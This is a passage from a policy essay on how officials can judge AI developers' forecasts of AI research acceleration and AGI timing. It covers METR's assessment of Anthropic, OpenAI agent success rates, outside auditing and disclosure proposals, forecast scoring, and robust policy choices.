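Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November figures. In October, the agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, double the March rate, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases with unclear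 outcomes. If agents fail more often in those cases, their true success rate is lower than reported.

| Measure | Reported figure | Main weakness | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August | Claude did the rating | Have outside researchers re-rate a random sample |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August | Counts running time, including failures | Compare with the number of finished experiments |
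| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone | 35% in October | OpenAI estimates both length and success | Inspect a random sample of the work |

None of these measures shows how much faster the models are improving. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because computing power may run short and the tasks that AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time.

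METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

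METR's estimate is uncertain but far better than employees' impressions. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees put the effect of AI as high as twelvefold. METR gave these answers little weight, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. An official who asked employees how much AI was helping them could easily have got an answer six times METR's figure.

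Looking only at released models would have misled an official into underestimating the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from those models that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models, so anyone checking a developer's claims needs access to those too.

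### Who could check the figures

US defence buying offers a precedent for such access. A Pentagon office called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation prepares or reviews an independent cost estimate before a major weapons programme can pass its main approval points. The office's analysts don't work for the programme or the contractor, and they have a legal right to the data they need.

METR's position was weaker because it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, Anthropic could decline its requests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where redactions affected them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it themselves.

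Liam Byrne, the chairman of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report in late November. White (2026), in a letter of 4 December titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title and date, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

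White's reason explains why Anthropic won't publish the material, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to show it to legislators in confidence. Such a refusal usually suggests that the evidence is weaker than the claim, but less so here, because METR has seen the evidence and Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions. Byrne instead inferred from the refusal that the companies put competition ahead of public safety.

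Other checks may follow. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House, through a body called the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Government laboratories that already test models could also sample the companies' research logs. Mowshowitz favours a stronger measure, a congressional subpoena for everything Anthropic knows about its own acceleration.

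Voluntary disclosure lets a company publish its numbers only when they suit it. OpenAI argued in September that the law should require it and its rivals to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

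Three bills before Congress in early December go further. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released. Chakravorti suggests requiring Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products do to people who don't own its shares. His proposal doesn't cover timelines, but a company could file its internal forecasts in the same way.

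If companies had to report how much of their research AI leads, and a law applied once that share reached half, they would have a reason to classify borderline tasks as collaboration. An outside body would therefore need to rate at least some of the tasks.

### Keeping score

An official who records forecasts can eventually judge a developer's reliability from evidence instead of guessing. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the probability a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose an OpenAI executive gives the company an 80% chance of meeting its current target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The score will be 0.04 if the company meets the target and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

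One score proves little, so an official needs a developer's record on many near-term forecasts. The official can then use that record to estimate the false-alarm rate in the Bayesian calculation. If 25 milestones were not reached on time, and the developer had predicted that 15 of them would be, its false-alarm rate is 60%, which can replace the invented 70%. A rate based on short-term forecasts may not hold for AGI, but it is a better starting point than a guess.

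Someone other than the forecaster should judge whether a forecast came true. OpenAI itself decided that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes no success rate. The result counts as a success if human help along the way is acceptable, but looks more doubtful if an intern should usually finish a day's work alone, since in October the agents did so for 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. An outside judge who had decided in 2025 how much help was acceptable could have given a clear answer.

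### The cost of discounting too much

In the worked example, an official who starts at 20% would move to 25% on the eager developer's forecast and to 60% on the reluctant speaker's. Ignoring the developer seldom matters, but ignoring the reluctant speaker as well could change almost any decision.

Suppose an emergency programme costs £1 billion and prevents £3 billion of damage if AGI arrives within three years, but does nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above one in three. At 25%, the programme loses an average of £250 million, so the official is right not to fund it on the eager developer's word. At 60%, it gains an average of £800 million, which an official who treats every statement from the industry as marketing would miss.

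Some well-informed outsiders underestimated the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. About six weeks before METR published its result, Anthropic estimated 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. These estimates may not all describe exactly the same quantity, but Anthropic, despite its interest in the matter, was closer to METR's result than Greenblatt was.

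Mowshowitz argues that nobody should have been surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was alarmingly fast. He is partly right, but employees who believe in short timelines would have sounded alarmed after a mediocre year too, so their alarm justified only a modest adjustment. The 1.5 figure justified a larger one because it was specific and could soon be tested by an outsider with access, such as METR, which was already inside the company.

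Discounting a forecast too little can also harm people who never heard it. Shrishak and Birhane report that in 2023 data centres used 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area, where a third of Ireland's population lives. If a government approves more data centres there because AGI is supposedly imminent, they will add to the load on the same grid whether or not AGI arrives.

### Policies for a near or a distant date

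An official can often avoid relying on a predicted date by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whether AGI arrives early or late. The losses below are invented and could be read as billions of pounds.

| Policy | Loss if AGI is near | Loss if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Launch a full emergency programme now | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare: hire testers, collect data, pass a law that takes effect at a measured threshold | 45 | 5 |

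If *p* is the probability that AGI is near, the expected loss is 100*p* from waiting, 30 from the emergency programme, and 5 + 40*p* from preparing. Preparing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 8% and 62.5%. The official in the worked example might have estimated *p* at 20%, 25%, 38% or 60%, depending on who gave the forecast and how much the official trusted them, and would prepare in every case.

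For power stations, an official could approve sites and transmission lines that factories and homes could also use, and release each stage of a data centre's connection as demand appears. The developer could also promise to pay for any capacity it requests but doesn't use. This would protect other customers and make the forecast more credible, because a company that doubted its own forecast would hesitate to sign.

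Labour ministries can collect better figures on AI and employment now, and design benefits that expand automatically if unemployment rises. Legislators could debate the difficult clauses of safety rules while there is time, and have them take effect when AI leads a set share of a company's research. That share would need frequent measurement, since Anthropic's rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

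A few decisions don't allow this flexibility. Advanced chips can't be recalled once a seller has shipped them, so an official considering an export licence has to settle on a probability that AGI is near and decide accordingly.
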